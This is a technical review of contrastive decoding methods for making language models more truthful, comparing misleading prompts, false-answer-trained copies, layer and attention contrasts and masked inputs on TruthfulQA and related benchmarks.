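Kim and colleagues ran that control on a different problem, getting models to follow unfamiliar instructions better. They tested the models on 119 tasks absent from their training, such as tagging keywords or rewriting questions, and scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer's words overlap, in order, with those of a reference answer. They used greedy decoding with β = 0.3 and tried four replacements for the real instruction: a truncated version with its remaining words shuffled, no instruction, a random word, and the "opposite" prompt.

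| Subtracted instruction | Tk-Instruct 770M | Tk-Instruct 3B | Tk-Instruct 11B | OpenSNI 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 41.10 | 45.36 | 46.01 | 48.05 |
| Truncated and shuffled | 41.68 | 46.37 | 46.98 | 48.46 |
| Empty | 41.79 | 46.35 | 47.29 | 49.04 |
| Random word | 41.77 | 46.46 | 47.26 | 49.00 |
| Opposite | 42.21 | 46.69 | 47.43 | 49.47 |

The opposite instruction gives the best score for every model. But the empty one achieves 62% to 90% of that gain, so most of the benefit comes from subtracting what the model would write without being told the task. In true-or-false tasks, for example, the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model often settled on one label, and the contrast made its answers more balanced. The order of the four prompts can also change. On a separate collection of instructions, the opposite prompt raised the smallest model's score by 0.17 points and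 the empty one by 1.32.

Scores fell on some tasks. With the opposite instruction, the 3-billion-parameter model gained almost six points on word analogies but lost three on keyword tagging and two and a half on question rewriting. OpenSNI 7B lost more than nine points, from 51.83 to 42.51, on tasks that require identifying the noun a gap or pronoun refers to. In one failure, the model was told to answer with one of two objects from the question, "for example 'trophy' and 'suitcase'". The question was about a patient whose doctor recommended exercise, and the right answer was "exercise". Ordinary decoding produced "diet", a wrong answer that does appear in the question, while the contrast produced "trophy", a word from the instruction's example.

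A likely reason is that "trophy" appeared in the real instruction but not in the opposite one, so it was much more probable under the real instruction and scored higher after the subtraction. For factual questions, the fix is to use the same question and formatting instructions in both prompts and change only the request for truth or falsehood.

Kim and colleagues also found that the bad instructions that lowered the score most when used alone helped most when subtracted. This fits the scoring rule, which changes nothing when the two framings agree. But not every kind of damage helps. When they lengthened the random instruction from one word to a hundred, the 3-billion-parameter model's score with the contrast fell from 46.46 to 46.11.

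Even a damaging prompt changes few of the words the model outputs. In classification tasks with OpenSNI 7B, the opposite instruction changed the top token at 60% of steps, but the contrast changed the chosen token at only 7%, mostly where the model had been unsure. The results also depend on greedy decoding. When Kim and colleagues sampled tokens at random instead, subtracting the empty instruction lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 43.17 to 41.61, because the contrast had flattened the probabilities and made poor tokens more likely to be chosen.

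An empty prompt does worse when the goal is to avoid a particular kind of bad answer. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied the contrast to safety by subtracting a prompt for an "unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest" assistant. On multiple-choice safety questions, Alpaca 7B averaged 61.80% with ordinary decoding. Subtracting an empty prompt lowered this to 60.04%, random words raised it to 62.57%, and a fluent reversed prompt did best, at 63.60%. The paper also found the same link between how much a prompt damages the model's answers and how much subtracting it helps. When ChatGPT reworded the reversed prompt in eight ways, all eight versions beat ordinary decoding on another 7-billion-parameter model.

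Truthfulness probably resembles safety in this respect, since subtracting the scores under a neutral prompt doesn't specifically penalize myths. The exact phrasing may matter little as long as the model understands the request, which isn't guaranteed.

### Can a model be wrong on request?

In 2022 most models could not follow an instruction to give a wrong answer. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, gave GPT-3 and OPT models instructions like "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question" and counted a response as right if the model preferred a wrong option. Larger models did worse, including larger versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The average of the scores on ordinary and reversed instructions stayed near 50% at every size, as expected on two-option questions if a model ignores the word "incorrect".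 For example, a model that picks the true option 80% of the time under both instructions scores 80% on one and 20% on the other.

A year later, results were slightly better for large models. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) used questions with two options, so that finding the wrong one takes the same knowledge as finding the right one, and put ten worked examples in the prompt. Every model tested, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families, was still less accurate at picking the wrong option than the right one. The gap narrowed with size, but models of 7 and 13 billion parameters often did worse than chance, meaning that they tended to give the right answer when asked for the wrong one. Most published tests of self-contrastive decoding use models of about this size and age.

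Newer models of the same size do much better. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly. The table shows how often each model still gave the right answer, counting only questions it got right under normal instructions.

| Parameters | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) |
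|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 79.8% | 95.7% |
| 2 billion | 92.1% | 98.0% |
| 4 billion | 36.1% | 80.7% |
| 9 billion | 20.1% | 25.1% |
| 27 billion | 0.5% | 4.2% |

These figures are averages over three wordings, from "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly" to a longer prompt that told the model to work out the correct option and then avoid it. The standard deviation between wordings was 28 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on school science, but below half a point for the largest model. So wording matters a great deal for a model that follows the request unreliably. DFHP compared only two prompts on one old model, which can't rule out a similar effect in other models.

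A model's size doesn't fully determine how well it gives wrong answers on request, however. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes a set of tasks that ask for incorrect answers, and its English scores ranged from 93.9 for OpenAI's o3-mini down to 0 for DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large model. Models that reason before answering mostly did better. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4 and the ordinary version 21.9. A reasoning model can work out the true answer first and then give a different one. Self-contrastive decoding, as described so far, scores the answer directly after the prompt, so the model can't reason first, although the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was able to answer wrongly without doing so.

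A model can fail all of these tests and still be useful for the contrast, because the tests record only which answer comes first, while the subtraction depends on how far the probabilities move. If the model ranks the truth just behind a myth, the subtraction may put the truth first even when asking for a falsehood makes the truth only somewhat less likely and leaves the model's top answer unchanged.

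### When the model avoids its own mistake

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the contrast will work either, because the tests mostly measure whether a model can avoid the right answer to questions it normally answers correctly. The contrast has to work on questions the model normally gets wrong.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied what happens inside models when a question contains a word like "not", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" When negation was added to questions the models had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they were confident in it. When the answer changed, 87% to 98% of the new answers stayed in the right category, such as another city in place of Madrid, which is the kind of wrong answer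 the incorrect framing is meant to elicit.

The mechanism is less encouraging. In the open models that Yoon and colleagues examined, negation weakened the parts that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote a stock alternative, such as "Paris". The models suppressed whatever they would otherwise have produced, and did not seem to use their knowledge of the right answer to decide what to exclude.

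Suppose a request for a wrong answer works the same way (a guess, since Yoon and colleagues studied negated questions). Say a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.45 and Canberra 0.35. Asked for a wrong answer, it lowers Sydney to 0.05 and Canberra to 0.20, and puts most of the rest on Paris. At β = 0.5, Sydney scores 0.70 and Canberra −0.24, so Sydney's lead grows from 0.25 without the contrast to 0.94. The penalty on Paris doesn't help, because Paris was never a likely answer. For the contrast to help, the model needs some sign that Sydney is a common mistake, separate from its own preference for Sydney.

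### Refusals and absurd answers

A model may also refuse to give false information. When the candidate answers are fixed, refusal by itself barely affects their ranking. If a refusal takes 95% of the probability under the incorrect framing and the true and false answers shrink by the same factor, both scores rise by the same amount. The contrast then leaves their order unchanged, as it would if the model had ignored the request.

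When the model writes its own answer, a refusal to give a wrong one can do harm. Suppose that under the correct framing the most likely first token is "I", the start of "I don't know", with a probability of 0.5, and that a guess has 0.2. Under the incorrect framing, "I" has 0.9 because it starts the refusal "I can't give false answers", and the guess has 0.02. At β = 0.5, "I" scores −0.64 and the guess scores 0.35. The subtraction replaces an admission of ignorance with a guess because the admission and the refusal start with the same word.

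Absurd falsehoods make the subtraction ineffective in a different way. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers of varying severity as training data. Asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced answers ranging from "Madrid" to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". Subtracting the second doesn't help, because no model would give it under the correct framing. Suppose that, when asked for a wrong answer, a model assigns a probability of 0.85 to an absurd one, 0.05 to the truth and 0.06 to the myth. If the correct framing gives the truth 0.35 and the myth 0.45, the myth still wins at β = 0.5, by 0.61 to 0.45. A prompt that asks for an *obviously* wrong answer could be worse still, because the model may avoid the myth for sounding true.

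Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a trivia prompt that asks for something closer to a myth. One of its options is to "mix up two things from the same field that are often confused". They also had GPT-4o check each answer and kept only confident wrong ones, discarding refusals and answers with a disclaimer. Self-contrastive decoding has no such filter, because the probabilities go straight into the score. But a user can run the same check in advance by having the model write answers under the incorrect framing and reading them. A better check uses questions with known myths and tests whether the myth's lead over the truth is larger under the incorrect framing than under the other one, since a prompt can produce many wrong answers without increasing that lead.

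## Prompted wrong answers compared with other sources of contrast

Asking for a wrong answer takes almost no setup, but it isn't always reliable. The scoring rule works with any second set of probabilities for the same answers, such as those from a copy of the model trained on falsehoods or from the same model with some of its parts switched off. These sources differ in how much work they take and in which kinds of error they exaggerate.

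### Several subtractions from one chat model

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*. Their method, Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, produces a version of the model that gets facts wrong, then subtracts that version's log-probabilities from the original model's. They contrasted several such versions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

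The source of contrast that took the least work was the chat model itself under a misleading prompt. This prompt changed Llama 2's standard instructions to describe an assistant that is "respectful but not honest" and should share false information when it doesn't know the answer. Another comparison subtracted the base version of Llama 2, the model before its chat training. The source that took the most work was a copy of the base model fine-tuned (trained further) on a small dataset of 10,000 false answers.

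| Subtracted from Llama 2 7B Chat | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 |
| Same model, misleading prompt | 37.87 | 57.77 | 33.94 |
| Base version | 41.79 | 60.44 | 34.38 |
| 7B copy trained on 294 real errors | 39.22 | 59.27 | 33.11 |
| 7B copy trained on 1,000 false answers | 39.12 | 57.61 | 30.68 |
| 7B copy trained on 10,000 false answers | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
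| 1.3B model trained on false answers | 43.01 | 65.57 | 38.20 |

The misleading prompt raised MC1 by a quarter of a point, or two questions out of 817. It raised MC3 by almost six points, so it moved other true answers above the false ones, but seldom the one marked as best. Subtracting the base version raised MC1 by four points, and subtracting the copy trained on 10,000 false answers raised it by almost nine.

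The second model's training seems to matter more than its size. When Zhang and colleagues followed Li and colleagues and subtracted the 7-billion-parameter chat model from the 70-billion-parameter one, MC1 fell from 37.70 to 33.66. Subtracting a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on false answers instead raised it to 51.04.

### Why a trained copy may be better to subtract

The 10,000 false answers came from HaluEval, a collection of false text built for testing models. Its makers had ChatGPT rewrite true content from existing datasets as false, then filtered out the poor results. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a conference in Bangkok, which ChatGPT might rewrite to place the conference in Singapore. The grammar and topic stay the same and one fact changes, which is close to what an incorrect framing should do. Zhang and colleagues found no exact matches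 or shared ten-word sequences between HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

A copy trained this way needs no instruction to give false answers, so it can't misunderstand or refuse one. It gets the same prompt as the original model, so the contrast can't pick up differences in instructions. A misleading prompt has to overcome the chat model's training in honesty, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it may also have had to overcome its own examples. They used TruthfulQA's standard six worked examples throughout, which have true answers. If those examples also followed the misleading instructions, they showed the model the opposite of what it had been told to do.

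The contrast strength may also have hurt the prompt's results. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 on TruthfulQA, with no plausibility cutoff. If the model mostly ignores the request for wrong answers, all answers get nearly the same score at that strength, so accidental differences between the two prompts decide the ranking. Bi and colleagues, who used other prompts and β = 0.5, got a larger gain from prompting on the same chat model.

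Zhang and colleagues instead trained a chat model on true answers, using 3,500 true biographies, and its FActScore fell from 63.8 to 28.7. The share of people it wrote biographies for when asked rose from 37.5% to 99.5%. The training probably taught it to answer whether or not it had information about the person.

### How much of the gain comes from falsehoods

The copy trained on false answers started from the base model, while the chat model gives the answers, so subtracting the copy also subtracts the differences between a base model and a chat model. Subtracting the base model without this training provides 4.2 of the 8.7 points gained on MC1, 5.8 of the 14.5 on MC2 and 6.3 of the 13.1 on MC3, so roughly half of the improvement does not depend on training on false answers.

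A small amount of false training data may even hurt. Subtracting the copy trained on 1,000 false answers gave an MC1 of 39.12, lower than the 41.79 from subtracting the unmodified base model. If that copy also started from the base model, the training made it less useful for subtraction, and only training on more data helped.

Zhang and colleagues asked the chat model 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia and had human experts pick out the wrong answers. Training on the 294 wrong answers they found worked slightly better than training on 1,000 invented ones, which makes sense because the contrast is supposed to penalize mistakes that the model really makes. Training on false summaries instead of false answers lowered MC1 by 1.1 points and MC2 by 5.4.

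In *DHI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make a hallucinating copy from true answers alone. They argue that a copy trained on a fixed set of false answers learns only those kinds of error. They had GPT-4o expand short correct answers into full sentences and marked the words that state the fact. The copy is trained as usual on the rest of each sentence, but with a changed objective meant to steer it away from the marked words. They also prevent the copy from using the marked words when it predicts later ones, so that the change doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence. Subtracting this copy from the same Llama 2 chat model gave 41.9 on MC1, 72.6 on MC2 and 45.0 on MC3.

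Guo and colleagues present their method as an improvement over Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, for which they list an MC1 of 40.5. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, reported 46.3, which would put the newer method more than four points behind. The two papers' MC2 and MC3 scores for the older method differ by at most a point, and the newer method is ahead on both metrics whichever paper's scores are used.

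Guo and colleagues' most interesting result is a control. A setting, α, determines how strongly training discourages the true words. At α = 0, training doesn't discourage them at all, yet subtracting the copy still gave scores of 39.5 on MC1, 68.7 on MC2 and 41.2 on MC3. That is 14.1 of the 18.0 points gained on MC2 and 13.1 of the 16.9 on MC3, but only 1.9 of the 4.3 on MC1. Guo and colleagues treat α = 0 as a failure because it scores below their best setting, but it scores far above ordinary decoding on MC2 and MC3.

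Falsehood may play an even smaller role. The paper describes a negative weight on the marked words, but its printed formula gives them a weight of α, which is never negative. If the code follows the formula, training doesn't push the copy away from the true words, and the copy only learns them less well than the others. Either way, large gains on MC2 and MC3 are weak evidence that a second model has learned to produce falsehoods.

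### Early layers and skipped layers

A language model is a stack of layers, each revising the output of the one before, and normally only the last layer's output becomes probabilities. DoLa, a method from Chuang and colleagues, also turns an earlier layer's output into probabilities and subtracts those from the final ones, on the reasoning that later layers add factual knowledge. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is likely in every layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes likely only in the higher layers. At each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. On the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised MC1 from 25.6 to 32.2 and MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8.

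The MC1 gain doesn't carry over to the Llama 2 chat model, where Zhang and colleagues found that DoLa lowered MC1 from 37.62 to 32.97 while raising MC2 to 60.84. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) reimplemented DoLa for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct and had another model judge the written answers. Out of 200 answers, the best of seven layer settings produced two fewer that were both true and informative than greedy decoding did.

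Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *PruneCD*. They measured the entropy of the token probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly, on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The full model's entropy was 1.37. The early layer's was 11.75, and an even spread over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give about 11.76, so the early layer was practically guessing at random. Subtracting the same log-probability from every token doesn't change their order. On average, fewer than one of the full model's 25 most likely tokens was also in the early layer's top 25.

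Picking the layer that differs most from the last one seems to make this worse. On TruthfulQA, DoLa nearly always picked the lowest candidate layer, which differs most mostly because the model has computed little of its answer by that point.

Yu and colleagues instead skip a few of the model's middle layers. This gave an entropy of 2.27 and about 15 shared tokens out of 25, so the damaged model still gives sensible answers. When they asked who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister, greedy decoding gave Asquith, and subtracting the damaged model's predictions gave the correct answer, Campbell-Bannerman. On TruthfulQA, MC1 rose from 38.61 to 42.78, while DoLa reached 38.73. Accuracy on grade-school math problems also rose, from 77.2% to 81.4%, so the method seems to correct general weaknesses more than the repetition of myths.

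### Disturbed attention

Attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next prediction. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) selects heads that strongly affect the model's right and wrong answers, then makes them weigh all earlier tokens equally, so irrelevant words count as much as relevant ones. *LayerCake* (2025) also disturbs attention, but varies the disturbance by token type and layer.

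Jiang and colleagues used the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to compare their method with a misleading prompt and with irrelevant words placed before the question. HellaSwag, in the last column, tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

| Contrast on LLaMA 7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.62 | 41.21 | 19.33 | 77.6 |
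| Misleading prompt | 28.02 | 43.55 | 22.51 | 80.3 |
| Irrelevant words in front | 28.51 | 48.85 | 25.10 | 79.7 |
| Disturbed attention | 25.45 | 53.71 | 26.50 | 84.2 |

Disturbed attention did best on HellaSwag, where the passage contains the information the model needs, but gained less than the misleading prompt on MC1. Irrelevant words scored higher than the misleading prompt on all three TruthfulQA measures, which suggests that asking for falsehoods added little on LLaMA 7B, as expected for a model with no training in following instructions.

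The TruthfulQA row for disturbed attention isn't really a case of subtracting errors. Jiang and colleagues use the form of the rule with γ, and their best setting was γ = −6. The score is then

$$6\log p_{\text{disturbed}}(y) - 5\log p_{\text{original}}(y)$$

which favors answers that are likely in the disturbed model and penalizes those that are likely in the original. In effect, the two models have swapped roles, with β = 5/6. This may say something about how LLaMA 7B handles myths, but it doesn't support the idea that disturbed attention produces the falsehoods that need subtracting. On Llama 2 7B the method lowered MC1 from 28.51 to 23.99.

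### Masked input

*Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025) randomly replaces 70% of the input tokens with a meaningless marker, then subtracts the model's predictions for this masked input from its predictions for the full input. In the paper's example, a text mentions a moldy banana and asks for its color. With "moldy" hidden, the model defaults to "yellow", so the subtraction favors "brown".

This penalizes answers that ignore the supplied text. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's exact-match score rose from 41.3% to 47.8%. All of the gain came from the unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.2%, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell slightly. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which supply no passage, accuracy fell by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

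Huang and Chen give no TruthfulQA result, but masking probably fails on myths for the same reason a neutral prompt does. With the word "mirror" hidden, "seven years of bad luck" is no longer a likely answer, so the subtraction does little to lower its score.

Huang and Chen also report a gain on TriviaQA, from 35.4% to 43.2%, but only when the model sampled tokens at random. With greedy decoding, it scored 48.3% without the contrast and 48.1% with it. The plausibility cutoff alone may account for much of the gain under sampling, as it did on image questions in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), but Huang and Chen didn't test the cutoff separately.

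### Costs and fair comparisons

The decoding times below are relative to ordinary decoding. Separate teams measured them on different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Source of contrast | Needed beforehand | Decoding time | Errors it should exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompt | A second prompt | 1.8 times | False answers given on request |
| Copy trained on false answers | False answers and a training run | 1.6 times | Plausible but altered facts |
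| Early layer | A range of layers to choose from | 1.2 times | Guesses made before later layers add facts |
| Skipped layers | Labeled questions to choose the layers | 1.1 times | Failures of recall |
| Disturbed attention | Labeled answers to choose the heads | 1.5 times | Neglect of relevant words |
| Masked input | Nothing | Not reported | Neglect of the supplied text |

The trained copy used by Zhang and colleagues also requires extra memory. They trained a small set of weights added to the base model but used the chat model to answer, so a user would need to keep both models in memory. They describe the extra memory as negligible because the set of added weights is small, which would be true if the weights had been added to the model that answers.

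Zhang and colleagues' results allow two fairly clean comparisons. The first is between the misleading prompt and the base version. Both need no extra training, and they were tested on the same questions with the same β, although that β may not suit the prompt. The second is between the base version and the copy trained on 10,000 false answers. These differ only in the fine-tuning, so the 4.5-point gap in MC1 is a reasonable estimate of what the fine-tuning added. The 8.5-point gap between the misleading prompt and the trained copy doesn't isolate the effect of training rather than prompting, because the starting model also differs. A fair test would fine-tune the chat model on the false answers or give the misleading prompt to the base model, but Zhang and colleagues report neither.

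Tuning makes some of the other comparisons uneven. Jiang and colleagues chose attention heads using TruthfulQA's labeled answers and reported their best runs, while the misleading prompt used no labels. Heads chosen on other tasks still beat ordinary decoding, so the labels don't explain the whole gain. But on the same LLaMA model, the prompted contrast in DFHP scored about the same as disturbed attention on MC2 and MC3 and almost five points higher on MC1. The setups differ, but a weak prompt in Jiang and colleagues' comparison probably made disturbed attention look better than it is.

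Yu and colleagues chose which layers to skip by their effect on TruthfulQA's MC1 score, so the four-point gain they report on MC1 is probably an overestimate. With layers chosen the same way and β fixed at 0.2, their method still gained four points on the math problems with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only half a point on TriviaQA.

Sun's results show how large such effects might be. A small trained add-on raised the TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points when its training data included 27% of the test questions, while a version trained on other data lowered it by 2.0. The two runs also differed in how they generated answers, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. A prompt written without looking at the test questions avoids this problem if the user also chooses β using other questions.

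## Results on multiple-choice questions

On TruthfulQA, contrasting two prompts raised MC1 by 2 to 17 points for each of the four chat models that Bi and colleagues tested. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and β was 0.5 for each. The table includes two rival methods. SLED tracks how a model's logits change from layer to layer and penalizes answers whose logits are unstable. RECITE has the model write out relevant facts before it answers.

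| MC1 | Ordinary decoding | SLED | RECITE | Two-prompt contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 33.66 | 37.08 | 32.19 | 42.59 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 31.95 | 41.37 | 41.98 | 49.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 48.59 | 45.41 | 49.79 | 50.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 46.88 | 44.92 | 47.24 | 54.95 |

Bi and colleagues also ran DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's predictions. It lowered MC1 on every model except Llama 3, including a drop of 11 points on Qwen.

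Self-contrastive decoding also scores highest on MC2, but it leads the next-best method by less than a point on every model. The MC1 results are better evidence because MC2 is easier to inflate. On MC1, self-contrastive decoding leads by 5 to 8 points on three of the models.

On Mistral the gain over ordinary decoding is only 2.2 points, or 18 questions out of 817. If the contrast changed the result on 100 questions, and each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a net change of about 10 questions in either direction would be typical. The gain of 18 is suggestive, but I wouldn't rely on it.

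### How much comes from asking for a true answer

In these tests, contrastive decoding added a prompt that asked for honesty and also subtracted the scores under the opposite prompt, while ordinary decoding did neither. Bi and colleagues' honesty test did not include the honest prompt alone as a baseline, so their results don't show how much each change contributed to the gains.

*Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality* (DFHP) includes that baseline for the original LLaMA, which has no chat training. The gains below are in points, and the contrast uses the role prompt at β = 0.5.

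| | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR Wiki | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 19.0 | 33.7 | 15.2 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Gain from the correct framing | +6.5 | +10.4 | +6.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Further gain from subtracting | +4.7 | +9.5 | +5.8 | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| 13B, correct framing alone | 27.1 | 45.5 | 22.1 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| Gain from subtracting | +2.3 | +8.7 | +5.0 | −0.4 | +3.2 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, more than half of the MC1 gain comes from a single prompt asking for a true answer, with no subtraction. Subtracting the scores from the prompt that asks for wrong answers adds 38 correct answers. On the 13-billion-parameter model, subtraction adds about 19, and the larger model ends up slightly behind the smaller one, at 29.4 against 30.2. The paper describes the 13B result on FACTOR Wiki as a relatively small gain, but its table shows a small loss.

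Even the 6.5-point gain may be weak evidence of honesty, because DFHP's baseline MC1 of 19.0 is low for this model. With ordinary decoding, Jiang and colleagues measured 23.6 and Chuang and colleagues 25.6. The correct framing raised DFHP's score to 25.5, about the same as Chuang and colleagues' baseline. DFHP's baseline used no prompt, whereas TruthfulQA's standard prompt has six worked examples, so perhaps any sensible prompt would have recovered most of those points.

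On FACTOR, by contrast, asking for a true answer had no effect, so any gain comes from the subtraction. DFHP chose β using TruthfulQA scores, so that choice does not bias the FACTOR results. The gain of 3 to 4 points on news, at both model sizes, is the best evidence in the paper that subtraction helps beyond TruthfulQA. The Wikipedia results are much less encouraging.

Bi and colleagues tested prompts without the contrast in another experiment, where the goal was to follow a supplied text that contradicts what the model has learned. Llama 2 7B Chat gave the text's answer to 43.4% of questions from Natural Questions with ordinary decoding, 74.6% with a reworded prompt, and 76.0% with the contrast. Across four models and three question sets, the better of two reworded prompts achieved more than half of the contrast's gain by itself in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in two of those it did better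 than the contrast.

The subtraction still clearly reduced the answers that Bi and colleagues wanted to suppress. In the Llama 2 example, 15.4% of outputs gave the answer from memory with the reworded prompt, and 6.4% did with the subtraction. So the prompt accounted for most of the increase in the wanted answer, while the subtraction helped more with reducing the unwanted one. Their relative contributions may differ for honesty, because a trivia question doesn't give the model the right answer as a supplied text does.

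### Two very different gains on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, also tried subtracting Llama 2 7B Chat's scores under a misleading prompt, which raised MC1 by a quarter of a point. Bi and colleagues gained almost 9 points with the same model and benchmark. Of the 8.7-point difference between these gains, 4.0 points come from Bi and colleagues' lower result with ordinary decoding and 4.7 from their higher result with contrastive decoding.

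| | Zhang and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MC1, ordinary decoding | 37.62 | 33.66 |
| MC1, contrast | 37.87 | 42.59 |
| MC3, contrast | 33.94 | 33.89 |
| First prompt | The usual instructions | A prompt that encourages honesty |
| Second prompt | "Respectful but not honest" | A prompt that discourages honesty |
| β | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plausibility cutoff | None | Part of the general method |
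| Worked examples | Six, with true answers | Not described for this test |

The different starting points are more puzzling, because ordinary decoding uses neither β nor the incorrect framing. Different ways of scoring the answers could explain them, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the choice of scoring method seemed to matter more for weaker models.

But the DoLa results are evidence against that explanation. Both teams ran DoLa on Llama 2 and got similar MC1 scores, 32.97 and 32.68, which would be a coincidence if they had scored answers in very different ways.

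The results for Llama 3 show a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues measured an MC1 of 38.61 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ordinary decoding and 38.73 with DoLa. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, an earlier version of the same size, Bi and colleagues reported 31.95 with ordinary decoding and 39.16 with DoLa. The two teams' DoLa scores nearly agree, but Bi and colleagues' ordinary score is well below Yu and colleagues'. In Bi and colleagues' tests, SLED and RECITE also raised Llama 3's score by 9 to 10 points, a large gain for methods that did little or nothing for Mistral and Qwen.

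I suspect Bi and colleagues ran ordinary decoding on the two Llama models in a slightly worse setup than the other methods, for instance without the instructions or worked examples used in the other runs. If so, the 17-point gain on Llama 3 is partly an artifact of that setup. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit the results for Mistral or Qwen, where ordinary decoding beat both DoLa and SLED.

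Bi and colleagues' 33.66% is 275 questions out of 817. No whole number of questions out of 817 gives Zhang and colleagues' 37.62%, so they must have averaged over something else, such as several runs or batches of unequal size. This difference would rarely move a score by 4 points, but it means the two teams' evaluations weren't identical.

The different end points have more candidate explanations, and the papers document most of them:

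- **The first prompt.** Zhang and colleagues kept the usual instructions, so their quarter of a point comes from the subtraction alone. Bi and colleagues' gain also includes the effect of asking for honesty.
- **The contrast strength.** A β of 1 may be too high, but going from 0.5 to 0.8 cost Bi and colleagues only about 2 of the 10 points they had gained on the average of the three TruthfulQA scores. Unless the score collapses between 0.8 and 1, β isn't the whole story.
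- **The worked examples.** Six true answers in the prompt may have weakened Zhang and colleagues' request for false ones.
- **The wording of the second prompt.** "Not honest" may be a weaker request than one for a wrong answer, especially for a chat model that still gets the rest of its usual instructions.

If Zhang and colleagues' baseline is right, Bi and colleagues' final score is a gain of 5 points, some of which comes from the honest prompt. A fair estimate is therefore that the subtraction adds between 0 and 5 points of MC1 on this model. DFHP's gains of 4.7 and 2.3 points on older models fall in the same range. An experiment could narrow the estimate by running both pairs of prompts in the same code, at β = 0.5 and β = 1, with the first prompt of each pair alone as a baseline.

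### Scoring well without the question

A real gain in MC1 may not mean that a model prefers answers because they are true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden.

One trick is to rule out options that mean the same thing. If one option says a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be right, because only one option is correct. Another trick is to pick the odd one out, such as the option that says nothing will happen to you when the other four describe bad things that will. On a sample of 256 questions, always picking the odd one out would score about 73%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

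Both tricks require the model to see all the options together. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the original MC1 instead takes the log-probability of each answer separately and picks the highest, and listing all the options in the prompt became common only later. A model that scores one answer at a time doesn't have the other options in its prompt, so it can't use the fact that two of them are paraphrases. If the contrast experiments used this standard scoring, as the MC2 and MC3 results suggest, odd-one-out cues can't explain their gains.

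The benchmark's creators released a two-option version in 2025 to address the problem. It pairs each true answer with one false answer of similar format and length where possible. They also argue that models hadn't been exploiting the old version much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the full list. That test is lenient because guessing scores 50% with two options, so you would expect higher scores even from a model that had exploited the old version.

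The two-option version has its own cues, which are visible in a single answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their length, and their variety. Without using the questions or the meaning of the answers, the classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where chance is 50%.

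Most of this comes from negation. Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than a point. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. One legitimate reason is that the questions are about popular misconceptions, so "no" is often the right answer, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge.

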